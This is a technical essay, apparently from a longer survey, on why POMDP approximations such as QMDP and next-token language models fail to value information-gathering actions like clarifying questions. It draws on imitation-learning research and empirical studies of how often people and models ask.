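The draft scores 0.98 because QMDP assumes the assistant will notice and correct any mistake in it. But the assistant learns nothing from drafting a summary, so it has to guess on the second message. Under QMDP, it would ask a question only if asking lowered the score by less than 0.02.

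Arora and colleagues' other example has the same structure and clearly shows the skipped detour. A drone starts in the centre of a three-by-three grid and has to find a car in one of the other cells. Each move carries a penalty of 1, except that entering the car's cell gives a reward of 100. The drone can also climb, for a penalty of 2, to see where the car is. The flight ends when the drone returns to the centre or its penalties total more than 5.

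If the drone knew the car's location, it would score 99 for a car directly north, south, east or west, and 97 for one in a corner. The average is 98, and climbing first lowers it by 2, to 96. Setting off north without looking would lose no points if the car were on the northern side, 2 if it were directly east or west or in a southern corner, and 4 if it were directly south. The average loss is 1.5, so QMDP scores the move north at 96.5 and the drone doesn't climb.

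The drone does not actually know where to go after its first move. Arora and colleagues calculate that an agent using QMDP at every step averages 34.125, against 96 for one that climbs first. Yet the QMDP scores differ by only half a point. If the penalty for climbing were 1, QMDP would score climbing at 97 and choose it, for reasons unrelated to the view.

### Where QMDP works

According to Arora and colleagues, QMDP and similar methods do well in problems where rewarding actions also produce the needed changes in belief. They mention robot manipulation planning and shared autonomy, where a robot helps a person steer towards an object without knowing which one the person wants. The method probably suits shared autonomy because the person's steering reveals the goal as the robot moves, so the robot has little need to ask.

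A chat assistant benefits in the same way if its users complain. When users always object to the wrong version and an objection reduces the reward by 0.2, QMDP gives sending the summary a value of 0.92, which is exactly right. Its value of 0.76 is also right when users object to only half of the wrong replies and accept the rest. The conversation continues only if the user has objected, so the assistant knows the goal from the next step on.

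QMDP's other advantage is speed. According to Hauskrecht, one exact update can produce a number of linear functions that grows exponentially with the number of possible observations, while QMDP needs only one function per action. He tested it on a maze of 20 rooms in which a robot's moves went astray 30% of the time and its wall sensors made frequent errors. The exact algorithms he tried couldn't solve even this small problem. Choosing moves directly from the QMDP scores was much faster than one-step *lookahead*, which calculates one step exactly, including observations, and uses QMDP only to estimate the value of what follows. However, lookahead tended to earn more reward.

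Looking further ahead eventually stops the assistant from stalling. At a belief of 0.6, QMDP's estimate of the future is 0.95. With one exact step, stalling scores −0.05 + 0.95 = 0.90, which ties with asking, because the calculation now accounts for "OK" leaving the belief unchanged. With two exact steps, stalling falls to 0.85 and the assistant asks. If the penalty for stalling were 0.01 instead of 0.05, the assistant would need ten exact steps, and the number of possible conversations to consider usually multiplies with each step. Ross and colleagues survey planners that search a few steps ahead from the current belief and use rough estimates such as QMDP beyond that.

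Hauskrecht's *fast informed bound* is a closer approximation than QMDP because it keeps some of the observations. It assumes, in effect, that the agent learns the state one step late. In the Guessing POMDP, an agent that waits then learns where the system was before the wait, and the system is still there with probability 0.8. Waiting therefore scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, which is lower than QMDP's 0.95 but above the 0.5 from guessing. In the tiger game, the fast informed bound is 87.2, the QMDP estimate is 189, and the true value is 19.4. Hauskrecht proved that the bound always lies between the true value and the QMDP estimate. It also led to better moves than QMDP on average in the maze, though he cautions that no theory guarantees this elsewhere.

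A user's goal doesn't change during the conversation, however, so learning it one step late is as good as learning it at once. In the running example, the fast informed bound therefore gives the same scores as QMDP, including 0.95 for the stall. *Hindsight optimization*, a related method, doesn't help either. It treats chance events as settled in advance along with the hidden state. According to Arora and colleagues, this makes its estimate looser than QMDP's. The running example has no chance events once the goal is fixed, so the two methods give it identical scores.

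Krale and colleagues tighten the fast informed bound by delaying the revelation to two steps and, in two further versions, by comparing uncertain beliefs with other uncertain beliefs, where possible, instead of only with certainty. Those two versions give the correct value for the Guessing POMDP, 0.5. The team also ran a solver that converges on the exact answer, starting it from the fast informed bound or from one of two refinements. They left out the third refinement because it usually takes too long to compute. An overestimate helps such a solver rule out actions that can't be best. On one maintenance problem, the two-step version cut the solving time from 616 to 106 seconds. The gains were small where all the uncertainty lay in the starting state, as it does with a user's goal. On the smaller of two test problems of this kind, in which a rover has to find out which rocks are worth sampling,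 the fast informed bound and all three refinements gave 18.3, while the true value was about 16.9.

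## Next-token prediction as an average over possible goals

A language model that has learned from people's replies also averages over goals, but it averages how people would reply under each goal, whereas QMDP averages the scores of the replies. So in the running example, an assistant using QMDP asks which version the user wants, while a model that only predicts sends one of the two.

### The posterior predictive distribution

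Suppose the training text contains many conversations that begin with the same request x, each followed by a demonstrator's reply. Pick one of them at random. The probability that its user had goal g and that the demonstrator wrote reply y is the probability of the goal given the request, multiplied by the probability that a demonstrator serving that goal writes y. Adding these products over all the goals gives the probability of the reply:

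P(y | x) = Σ b(g) × D(y | g, x)

b(g) is the belief from Bayes' rule, and D(y | g, x) describes what the demonstrators tend to write given g and x. Statisticians call the result the *posterior predictive distribution*, which is the probability of the next words averaged over hypotheses, weighted by their probability given the text so far.

If every demonstrator knew which version the user wanted and sent it, the formula gives

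- a summary: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6
- a trimmed text: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4
- a question: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0 = 0

Training pushes a model towards these proportions. The usual measure is the *log loss*, which is the pretraining score with its sign reversed, so lower is better. If each version is treated as a single possible reply, a model that predicts 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.97 bits, while an overconfident model that predicts 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 1.42 bits. A model that gives a clarifying question a probability of 0.05 and splits the rest in the same 0.6 to 0.4 ratio has a loss about 0.07 bits above the minimum, because nobody in these conversations asked one. The loss does not measure how much better the reply could have been after the user answered the question.

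*Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) studies prediction on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step under a rule. It proves that no predictor has a lower expected log loss than the posterior predictive distribution, assuming that the rules occur with the prior probabilities used to compute that distribution. The hidden rule in that study corresponds to the user's goal in a conversation.

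A language model predicts one token at a time, and the formula applies at every token. Suppose half of all summaries begin with "The", and a quarter of the trimmed texts do. The model gives "The" a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4. If the model picks "The", the word becomes part of the text so far, and Bayes' rule raises the probability of a summary from 0.6 to 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75. After a few sentences only one version fits. The finished reply is therefore a complete summary with probability 0.6 or a complete trimmed text with probability 0.4, not a blend.

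The 0.75 is a good estimate of how a demonstrator's text would continue, but a bad estimate of the user's goal, which did not change when the model happened to write "The". For the same reason, *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference* (Ortega and Braun, 2013) leaves an adaptive agent's own actions out of the agent's belief updates. A plain predictor includes them, so after guessing that the user wants a summary, it will interpret the user's next ambiguous remark as coming from someone who wanted one, because in training only such people received summaries.

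### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes the training text, and a network could produce the same probabilities without representing goals. For example, it might just learn that summaries follow this request 60% of the time. Dividing the users differently, such as by whether they are busy, could also give the same probabilities for the replies. Finding no internal variable for "what the user wants" in a model would therefore not be evidence against the formula, and finding one would not show that the model uses it to plan.

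The belief b(g) also reflects the goals of the people in the training text. The 0.6 in the example came from the habits of people who write to assistants. If the matching passages had come mostly from editors and their authors, 80% of those people might have wanted a trimmed text, and a model that reproduced the average exactly would be wrong about its actual users' goals.

Real networks only approximate the average. Most conversations appear nowhere in the training text, so the model has to generalise from similar ones, and no setting of its parameters may match the data exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) analyses next-token prediction as imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's actions. It proves that when no available model fits the data, the error of any next-token method relative to the best available model can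 grow in proportion to the length of the text. Long replies may therefore drift from anything a demonstrator would have written. This weakens the claim that models reproduce the average, but it gives no reason to expect the errors to produce useful questions.

### The argument that a predictor has no reason to ask

With the formula in place, the argument against prediction is short.

1. Given a conversation, the model produces each reply with the probability that the posterior predictive formula assigns to it.
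2. The demonstrators knew the user's goal and wrote what suited it.
3. A demonstrator who knows the goal does not ask about it.

So the model doesn't ask about the goal. And if a model does ask, the worth of the answer is not the reason.

The first conclusion follows because a demonstrator of this sort, a *goal-informed demonstrator*, asks with probability 0 under every goal, so the average over goals is also 0. The model's uncertainty makes no difference. Asking would raise the expected score from 0.6 to 0.9 at a belief of 0.6 and lower it at a belief of 0.95, but the formula gives the question a probability of 0 in both cases.

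Robotics researchers call the same problem the *imitation gap*, the loss that results when a learner copies a demonstrator who knew more than the learner does. According to *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024), an expert who can see everything never demonstrates exploration, so a learner that naively copies the expert never explores either. The paper proposes adding a prior over possible rewards to the demonstrations, which lets the agent balance copying the expert against reducing its own uncertainty.

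*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) gives a simple example. An agent starts in the middle of a line, and its goal is at one end. The teacher can see the goal and always walks straight to it. The student can see only a short distance and learns the teacher's behaviour averaged over the two possible goals, so it steps left or right with equal probability until an end comes into view. If that happens 8 steps from the start, the random walk takes 64 steps on average, whereas a student that picked a direction and kept to it would need 8 steps to find out whether it was right. A language model avoids this wandering because it conditions on its earlier words, so it picks a direction at random and then keeps to it.

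Premises 2 and 3 are empirical claims about the people who wrote the training text, and both have exceptions. Some demonstrators asked because they did not know the goal, while others knew it and asked anyway, out of politeness or to make the other person think. If 5% of demonstrators ask "which version?" regardless of what the user wants, the model outputs that question 5% of the time.

The second conclusion holds despite these exceptions, because it needs only premise 1. The formula doesn't include the value of an answer, so that value can affect the model's behaviour only through what demonstrators did. If some demonstrators had good reasons for asking questions, a model may copy them and ask in many of the right places. Whether the argument still matters in that case depends on whose uncertainty led to the question.

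Suppose the demonstrators are perfect planners who often work with the person making the request. They are 95% sure what that person wants, so asking is worth only 0.05 to them, less than the 0.1 penalty for asking, and they rightly send the likelier version without asking. A model given only the words "shorten this report" assigns the likelier goal a probability of 0.6, so asking would be worth 0.4. The model copies the planners' replies and doesn't ask, though any of them would have asked if they had only the model's information.

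### Sampling one reply

A model that never asks about the user's goal can draw its reply at random from its predicted distribution or always send the likelier version. A random draw matches the goal with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and the likelier version matches it with probability 0.6. Both fall well short of the 0.9 that asking first would have scored in the running example. *Spatial Induction Heads* gives the same comparison at odds of 0.9 to 0.1, where a sample is right 82% of the time and the likeliest prediction 90%.

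Developers can choose settings between these two. A model's *temperature* controls how strongly it favours likelier continuations, by raising each probability to a power and rescaling. If the power is 2 and applies to whole replies, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become about 0.69 and 0.31, and the expected score rises to 0.54. The question's probability stays at 0 at any power, so adjusting the temperature cannot make a model of goal-informed demonstrators ask it.

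The most likely single reply may not be the more likely version, because a summary can be worded in many ways. Suppose 10% of demonstrators ask which version the user wants, always in the same words, and the others send the right version in one of ten equally common wordings. Each wording of the summary then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 ÷ 10 = 0.054, and each wording of the trimmed text has 0.036. The question has a probability of 0.1, so a model that always chose the most likely complete reply would ask every time and score 0.9. It would ask even if the user certainly wanted a summary, because questions vary less in wording than summaries do, and each wording of the summary would have a probability of only 0.09.

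### Thompson sampling

Drawing a reply from the predicted distribution is closely related to *Thompson sampling*, a method that draws one hypothesis from the belief and acts as if it were true. Ortega and Braun trace it to a 1933 paper in which Thompson considered how to test two drugs while giving the worse one to as few patients as possible. He suggested that if one drug currently has probability P of being better, a proportion P of the next patients should receive it and the rest the other. This avoids abandoning a good drug after a few unlucky results.

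*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) defines Thompson sampling as choosing each action with the probability that it is the best one. In practice, a program draws a hypothesis from its current belief and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) describes the same procedure for choosing between two options with unknown average rewards.

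In the example, Thompson sampling draws "wants a summary" with probability 0.6 and sends a summary, or draws "wants a trimmed text" with probability 0.4 and sends a trimmed text. Its replies have the same distribution as the predictor's. Ortega and Braun show why by writing an agent's action probabilities as a sum, over possible environments, of the belief in each environment times the policy suited to it. The posterior predictive formula has the same form. Sampling from that sum gives the same distribution of actions as sampling an environment and then following its policy.

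The predictor matches Thompson sampling only if the demonstrators always write the best reply for the goal. If they send the wrong version by mistake 10% of the time, the predictor copies their mistakes and sends a summary with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, while Thompson sampling still sends one with probability 0.6. The two also differ over a longer exchange if the predictor treats its own replies as evidence about the goal, because Thompson sampling updates its belief only on the user's behaviour before drawing again.

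Thompson sampling is known as a good way to explore, but how well it explores depends on the problem. It works well for choosing between drugs, because giving a patient a drug that might be the best one also reveals something about that drug. A clarifying question is only second best under either goal, so Thompson sampling never asks it. Crediting Russo and Van Roy (2014), *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (2018), a comparison of ways to apply Thompson sampling with neural networks, notes that the method never selects an action with no chance of being the best one, even when the information gained would justify taking it.

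Guessing does much better when users correct wrong replies. If users always object to a wrong reply and the penalty is 0.2, sending the trimmed text first scores 0.88 and sending the summary first scores 0.92. Thompson sampling mixes the two and scores about 0.90, the same as asking and slightly less than the best choice. A predictor does equally well if it responds to the objection as a demonstrator would. Ortega and Braun note that matching one's choices to the probabilities is clearly suboptimal when the probabilities are already known. This applies when the assistant has only one chance to reply, because it can't use what it learns from a wrong guess to help the same user.

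### Copying an oracle's scores

Imitation learning can also produce a QMDP policy, provided that the learner copies the right thing. In *Data-driven Planning via Imitation Learning*, Choudhury, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2017) studied how robots can explore and find paths without a map. Treating this as a POMDP would mean maintaining a belief over every possible map, and there are far too many maps for that. The map is available in simulation, though, so they trained the robot's policy to imitate a *clairvoyant oracle*, a program that uses the map to calculate the best moves.

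In the main procedure, the computer picks a map, runs the robot for a while to produce a history of moves and measurements, and tries a random next move. The oracle then takes over, and the computer records the total reward from that point. The learner is trained to predict these totals from the history alone.

In the example, the computer picks a user with a goal, shows the learner "shorten this report", tries one of the three messages, and lets an oracle that can see the goal finish the conversation. About 60 of every 100 users want a summary, so sending one scores 1 for those 60 and 0 for the other 40. The learner can't tell the users apart, so the prediction with the least squared error is the average, 0.6. Sending a trimmed text averages 0.4. Asking the question averages 0.9, because the oracle then sends all 100 users the right version. These averages are the QMDP scores, and the learner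 asks because the question scores highest.

Choudhury and colleagues state this in general terms. Their Definition 2 introduces a *hallucinating oracle* (the name has nothing to do with language models inventing facts), which sees only the history x and values each action a by averaging the clairvoyant oracle's values over the states g that are still possible:

Q_hall(x, a) = Σ P(g | x) × Q_oracle(g, a)

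Their Lemma 1 shows that the policy that best imitates the clairvoyant oracle during training is also the policy that best imitates the hallucinating oracle when it runs. They point out that the hallucinating oracle is equivalent to QMDP. The proof uses Bayes' rule to reorder an average. Averaging the oracle's values over all pairs of maps and histories gives the same result as averaging first over the maps that fit each history, and then over the histories. An earlier paper, *Adaptive Information Gathering via Imitation Learning* (Choudhury, Kapoor and colleagues, 2017), contains the full proof.

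The lemma is relevant to language models because the learner never calculates a belief. It averages over hidden states during training because it has to give one answer for all the cases it can't distinguish. A network can come to average over goals in the same way, without representing them.

In Choudhury and colleagues' experiments, the method earned up to 39% more reward than standard heuristics on exploration tasks. These tasks suited QMDP because useful moves also reduced the uncertainty. As an example of where the method fails, they describe a robot trapped in a dark room. It loses reward every moment it stays, and it can't see the door, but it can flick a light switch. They argue that the oracle always heads for the door and gains nothing by turning on the light, so the robot learns to search blindly.

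Their explanation fits a robot that copies the oracle's moves better than one that copies its scores. Random moves during training would include flicking the switch, so the learner would also record a score for that. Suppose the door is 10 steps to the left with probability 0.6 or 10 steps to the right with probability 0.4, and flicking the switch takes as long as one step. Flicking it adds 1 step to what an oracle would need. Stepping left adds nothing if the door is on the left and 2 steps if it is on the right, an average of 0.8. QMDP therefore walks left in the dark and needs 18 steps on average, whereas turning on the light first would take 11. If the switch took only half as long as a step, QMDP would turn on the light, but a robot that copied the oracle's moves would never do so, however quick the switch was.

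### Copying an oracle's choices

Some of the same researchers later made this change. Bhardwaj, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Experience in Lazy Search*, studied a robot that has to find the shortest clear path while checking as few path segments for obstacles as possible. Calculating the oracle's scores slowed training significantly, so they trained the learner to predict which segment the oracle would check. They justified this with an inequality based on the fact that an unnecessary check wastes at most one unit in their problem. A policy's average score relative to the oracle is therefore at least its rate of agreement with the oracle, minus 1.

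The inequality also holds in the running example, where no message loses more than 1, but it is very loose in one row:

| Assistant's next message | Average loss compared with an oracle | How often the choice differs from the oracle's |
|---|---|---|
| Send the summary | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Send the trimmed text | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ask which one | 0.1 | 1 |

A learner that copies the oracle's scores minimises the first column of numbers and asks, while one that copies its choices minimises the second and sends the summary. The oracle never asks, and a learner that copies its choices is penalised as much for a question that slightly delays the right reply as for a wrong reply. Bhardwaj and colleagues still describe their learner as in effect imitating the hallucinating oracle, citing the 2017 lemma. This is probably harmless in their problem, where every check both informs the robot and advances the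 search, and they acknowledge that the gap between QMDP and the best policy can be large when a task requires a lot of active information gathering.

A language model is like the learner that copies choices, because its training text contains demonstrators' replies but no record of how well the replies they rejected would have served the user. Simple agreement rewards the model only for finding the most common reply, while log loss also rewards it for matching the proportions of the replies. Neither measure gives credit for an alternative that was nearly as good under every goal.

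### Three ways of averaging

| Method | What it averages over the belief | Choice in the running example | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, sampling a reply | Probabilities of replies | Summary 60% of the time, trimmed text 40% | 0.52 |
| Prediction, likelier version | Probabilities of replies | Summary | 0.60 |
| Thompson sampling | Nothing in a single run; it draws one goal | Summary 60% of the time, trimmed text 40% | 0.52 |
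| QMDP | Scores of actions | Ask | 0.90 |

A language model that predicts demonstrators who knew the user's goal behaves differently from a QMDP planner, although both average over a belief and neither plans to learn. QMDP fails by stalling with "Let me look into that for you", or by asking again and again when the user's answers are unreliable. The predictor does neither and replies at once, because a demonstrator who knew the goal had no reason to stall. When the user's answers are right only 60% of the time, sending the summary at once is the best choice, and a predictor that sends the likelier version of the summary does this without calculating how reliable the answers are.

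What the two have in common shows up when the question stays the same and only the information in the answer changes:

| | User answers truthfully | Answer is right 60% of the time | User always says "either is fine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value of asking once, then replying | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| QMDP score for asking | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Predicted probability of asking | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither method assigns value to the information an action reveals. QMDP assumes the goal will become known, and the posterior predictive formula has no term for the future.

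QMDP takes the penalty for asking a question into account. If that penalty rose from 0.1 to 0.5, QMDP's score for asking would fall to 0.5, and it would send the summary instead. A predictor's probability of asking would change only if the higher penalty were apparent in the conversation and demonstrators had behaved differently in similar conversations.

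## What the model inherits from the writers of its training data

The argument that a predictor has no reason to ask questions assumes that the writers of its training text knew what their readers wanted. This is true of only some writers. A model trained to predict all of them will copy those who asked as well as those who didn't, so it matters who the writers were and what they could have known.

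### Who knew the goal, and who could ask

The author of a manual, a news article or a computer program generally knows what it is for. An author who is unsure may email an editor or a client to ask how long the piece should be, but few people publish such emails with the finished piece. Training data made up of finished documents therefore contains many answers to such questions but few of the questions themselves.

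In supervised fine-tuning data, the same person sometimes writes both the instruction and the reply. Someone who writes "shorten this report" and then a one-paragraph summary already knew they meant a summary, so nothing in the pair shows that the request was ambiguous.

In other cases one person writes the request and another writes the reply. The replier doesn't know the goal, but if the form has room for only one reply, asking a question would leave the request unanswered. If the replier thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the user wants the summary, the sensible choice is to send it. A model that learned from a thousand such writers would send the summary every time and score 0.6, which is better than the 0.52 it gets by sampling from writers who knew the goal. It still wouldn't ask, because the format keeps questions out of the training data however little the writers know.

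Support agents, tutors and people who help on forums often don't know the other person's goal and can ask about it, so a model could learn useful questions from their transcripts.

There seems to be no published count of how much training data comes from writers in each situation. The nearest evidence comes from *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023), which repeated the training recipe of Zephyr, an open-source assistant, and searched its data for questions. In UltraChat, the synthetic conversations used for fine-tuning, only 11.8% of samples contained a question from the assistant, and clarifying questions are a subset of those. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, attribute the shortage to logs of real users being noisy and often proprietary, and to the expense of hiring people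 to write expert exchanges. Most of the data probably comes from writers who knew the goal or couldn't ask about it, but the low share of questions doesn't prove this, because many requests are clear enough to answer at once.

### Averaging over what the teacher knew

When the writers know more than the model, the model learns an average of what they did. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* proves this for a learner that copies a teacher by minimising log loss. Let S be the whole situation, f(S) the part of it that the learner can see, and T(S) the teacher's probabilities for each action. After seeing o, the best possible copy of the teacher acts with the probabilities

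π(o) = E[T(S) | f(S) = o]

This is the teacher's behaviour averaged over all situations that look the same to the learner. In the running example, S is the request plus the user's goal and o is the request alone, so the average is the posterior predictive distribution.

The size of the imitation gap depends on how much more the teacher sees. In the team's "lighthouse" example, an agent walks along a line towards a goal at an unseen end. The team built a two-dimensional version and trained students with a fixed range of vision to copy teachers that saw equally far or farther. They trained 25 students for each pairing and tested each one over 200 episodes. Students did about as well as their vision allowed when the teacher saw no farther than they did, and much worse when it saw only slightly farther. Beyond that, the largest differences in vision didn't always give the worst results. An ideal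 demonstrator for an assistant would therefore start with only the knowledge the model has and act well on it.

The same paper's Poisoned Doors game is closer to the problem of the unasked question, because the student's best action never appears in the demonstrations. In the four-door version, one door opens only with a long code and always gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and the door that gives 2 changes each time. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and opens it. A student that copies the teacher opens one of those three doors at random and earns −0.67 on average. It would earn 1 by entering the code, but the teacher never does that.

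In the experiments, pure imitation scored −0.59, and methods that combined imitation with ordinary reinforcement learning reached only −0.17. A student that starts with imitation has to unlearn its habit and then find the right code by chance. Developers of assistants also start with imitation and add rewards later, but their models are in a better position because asking a question requires no secret code and some writers in the training text asked questions.

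*ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) comes close to a direct test with a language model. Its assistant prepares breakfast in a text-based household for a simulated user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. The teacher is the same kind of model with the preferences written into its instructions, so it never needs to ask. When the team trained the assistant on the teacher's actions, its questions fell from 2.3 per task to 0.9, and the share of preferences it satisfied fell from 34.3% to 16.5%. An untrained assistant that never asked satisfied 28.6%, so the lost questions alone can't explain the drop. Training by prediction alone might cause a smaller drop, because this method also taught the assistant to prefer the teacher's action to its own. Wherever the assistant had asked and the teacher had acted, the question counted as the worse choice.

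### Copying a habit of asking

A model learns to ask if enough of its demonstrators asked. Suppose that, among transcripts that begin like the current one, 30% come from assistants who didn't know the user's goal and always asked "which version?", and 70% come from assistants who knew it. The model then asks with probability 0.3, sends the summary with probability 0.42 and sends the trimmed text with probability 0.28. It also learns from the transcripts how to use the answer, so after asking it sends the right version. Its expected score is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.52 = 0.63, compared with 0.52 if none of the assistants had asked.

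Only transcripts that resemble the current conversation count towards the 30%. If the conversation opens like a customer-support chat, most similar transcripts come from people who couldn't have known the user's goal, so the model will ask much more often. The model may therefore ask in one setting and guess in another, even if its belief about the user is the same.

The copied habit has no connection to what a question costs:

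| Penalty for asking | Planner's choice | Planner's score | How often the copying model asks | Copying model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Ask | 0.90 | 30% | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | Ask | 0.70 | 30% | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | Send the summary | 0.60 | 30% | 0.51 |

A penalty for asking questions can still affect the model indirectly if it shows in the conversation. If users who wrote "I'm boarding in five minutes" received fewer questions in the training text, the model will ask such users fewer questions too, and may look exactly like a planner. The judgement it copied is reliable only when users' patience and the stakes are similar to those the writers faced.

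### How often people and models ask

People who are free to ask questions rarely do. In a 2023 study, Shaikh and colleagues took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which one person supported, taught or tried to persuade another. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave a language model the preceding conversation and had it write its own version. A second model then labelled both versions, distinguishing *clarifications*, which check what an earlier message meant, from *follow-ups*, which seek further information about it. "Which version?" is a clarification, and "Who is it for?" is a follow-up.

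| Share of messages | People: clarification | GPT-3.5: clarification | People: follow-up | GPT-3.5: follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 3.1% | 0% | 27.9% | 10.8% |
| English lessons | 3.8% | 0.6% | 12.0% | 11.6% |
| Persuasion | 0.3% | 0% | 8.2% | 1.7% |

The people's rates are low partly because most messages leave nothing to clarify. They don't measure how often a person would ask after an ambiguous request, which is the number that matters for the running example. Still, given these rates, adding ordinary human dialogue to the training text probably wouldn't by itself produce a model that asks a lot.

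The team also tried instructing GPT-3.5 to clarify when necessary and to ask follow-up questions. In the emotional-support conversations, its follow-ups rose from 10.8% of messages to 42.3%, well above the human rate, and its clarifications rose from 0 to 1.2%. The instruction made the model ask more often, but it didn't clarify where people had. The model's agreement with people about where to clarify was −0.02, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, while two people agreed at 0.48.

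Preference training may make things worse. In UltraFeedback, the preference data from the same Zephyr recipe, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, against 18.4% of the rejected ones. As the model trained on these preferences, its decisions about when to clarify matched people's less closely. But its rate of clarification was 0.5% before this training and 0.9% after, a difference within the margin of error, while follow-ups fell from 20.0% to 16.0%.

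In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) labelled logs from Bing Chat and from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. They report that the models were three times less likely to clarify than humans. These humans were the models' users, who clarified in 6% of their messages, compared with 2% for the models. This is weak evidence of how often a person in the assistant's place would clarify. The study also includes MultiWOZ, a collection in which a human plays the assistant, and those assistants clarified in 2% of their messages too. The tasks differ between the collections, so the match could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect from a model that had copied human assistants.

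The models differed from the human assistants more in how much they wrote, giving more than the user had asked for in 45% of their messages, against 5% for the humans. Shaikh and colleagues class this as a way of coping with ambiguity. In the running example, it would mean sending both versions and letting the user choose. This scores higher than asking a question, as long as sorting through the extra text lowers the score by less than 0.1. The habit can't come from human assistants like those in MultiWOZ. A more likely source is reward models, which other researchers have criticised for favouring long replies.

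Users did much of the repair, correcting a misunderstanding in 18% of their messages to the models, compared with 3% when a human played the assistant. In WildChat, 10.7% of sessions began by repeating or rewording a request from the previous half hour. A user who starts over this way leaves no objection in the original conversation for the assistant to learn from.

These figures all come from older models. Some newer models often ask questions in certain settings, as GPT-5 did in *Asking What Matters*, but the models Su and Cardie tested rarely did.

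### Putting questions into the training data

If few transcripts contain useful questions, developers can try to manufacture some. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, did this with three models. The first, Mistral 7B, asks the questions. The second plays a user with a hidden persona, a few sentences about that person's life. The third, GPT-4, knows the persona and writes an ideal reply to the user's request. For each pairing of a request with a persona, the team

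1. simulated ten conversations of up to three exchanges,
2. kept the one that made the ideal reply most probable in the original model's predictions,
3. trained the questioner on its own questions from that conversation, together with a reply that it had written itself after hearing the answers.

In the running example, "which version?" raises the probability of the right reply from 0.6 or 0.4 to nearly 1, while "who is it for?" leaves it unchanged, so the second step would keep the first question. The third step still trains the model by imitation, but the selection before it measures how much each conversation helped, which log loss on existing transcripts does not.

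After two rounds of training, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's on 72% of tasks, where 50% would mean no improvement. The win rate fell to 65% and 62% when other models played the user. When the original model wrote the replies after the trained model's conversations, the win rate peaked at only 57%, so much of the gain seems to have come from learning to use the user's answers. The method also doesn't penalize questions, and the team set the length of each conversation at random, so it can teach a model what to ask but not whether asking is worth the user's time.

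The imitation gap also appeared in one variant of this experiment, in which the questioner trained on GPT-4's ideal replies instead of its own. Its win rate fell and then settled at about 50%. GPT-4 had used details of the persona that never came up in the conversation. For example, its job interview advice for an astrophysicist who sails mentions that sailing calms her. A model trained on such replies learns to assert things about users that they never told it, and Andukuri and colleagues attribute the poor result to this kind of invention.

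Reflection-DPO, the method Patel and colleagues propose for their breakfast assistant, adds questions to the training data where the assistant lacks information the teacher has. When the two choose different actions, the assistant sees both and proposes a question that might have helped it predict the teacher's choice. If the question raises the probability the assistant gives to the teacher's action by enough, the question becomes the preferred action. Otherwise, the teacher's action becomes the preferred one, unless the assistant gives it far too low a probability, in which case the example is dropped. About 37% of the resulting examples were questions.

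With users it hadn't encountered in training, the assistant satisfied 42.9% of preferences and asked 9.5 questions per task. An assistant that asked before every action satisfied 50.8% with 22.4 questions, and the teacher, which also made mistakes, satisfied 65.5%. Unlike the untrained assistants, the trained one asked more questions when more preferences applied.

The assistant asked more questions than it needed to, which Patel and colleagues attribute to the lack of any penalty for asking. The selection of training examples may also contribute, because the method skips cases where the assistant and teacher already agree. Suppose the assistant has a belief of 0.95 that the user wants the summary, and would send it. It agrees with the teacher for 95 users out of 100, so the method skips those cases. The other five each teach it to prefer a question. The training data then contain little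 evidence that the summary was usually right, and the assistant learns to ask although the answer is worth only 0.05.

Training on manufactured questions doesn't always change a model's behaviour much, either. When the team used plain supervised fine-tuning on the same examples, the assistant asked only 2.9 questions per task, up from 2.3. The team attributes the small increase to overfitting on a small dataset. So a model that predicts well asks as often as its demonstrators in familiar conversations, but a real model's rate can be very different.

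Huang and colleagues found that it also matters who wrote the questions. Their models had to gather missing requirements for professional writing tasks, and the score was the share of those requirements that the finished text met. Fine-tuning on synthetic conversations lowered the score from 0.50 to 0.46 for Qwen 2.5 and from 0.51 to 0.47 for GPT-4o. The model that wrote those conversations had been given the hidden requirements, so its questions asked for information it already had. Training GPT-4o on questions from transcripts of real meetings, where the speakers presumably wanted the answers, raised its score to 0.57. The training methods also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the questions. Qwen did best, at 0.65, with reinforcement learning that rewarded each question for drawing out hidden information.

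### Supplying what the demonstrations leave out

A developer who can't find ignorant demonstrators can ask an informed one to act as if it were ignorant. In *Better Than Your Teacher*, Choudhury and Sodhi (2024) trained agents this way for text-based household games. The teacher knew where every object was, but they told it to correct the student without using that knowledge openly. If the student had to find a mug, the teacher would suggest checking the places where mugs usually are instead of naming the right cupboard. After training, a small model, Llama 3 8B, solved 91.8% of unfamiliar games. GPT-4o, which had served as the teacher, solved 65.7% when it played without the hidden information.

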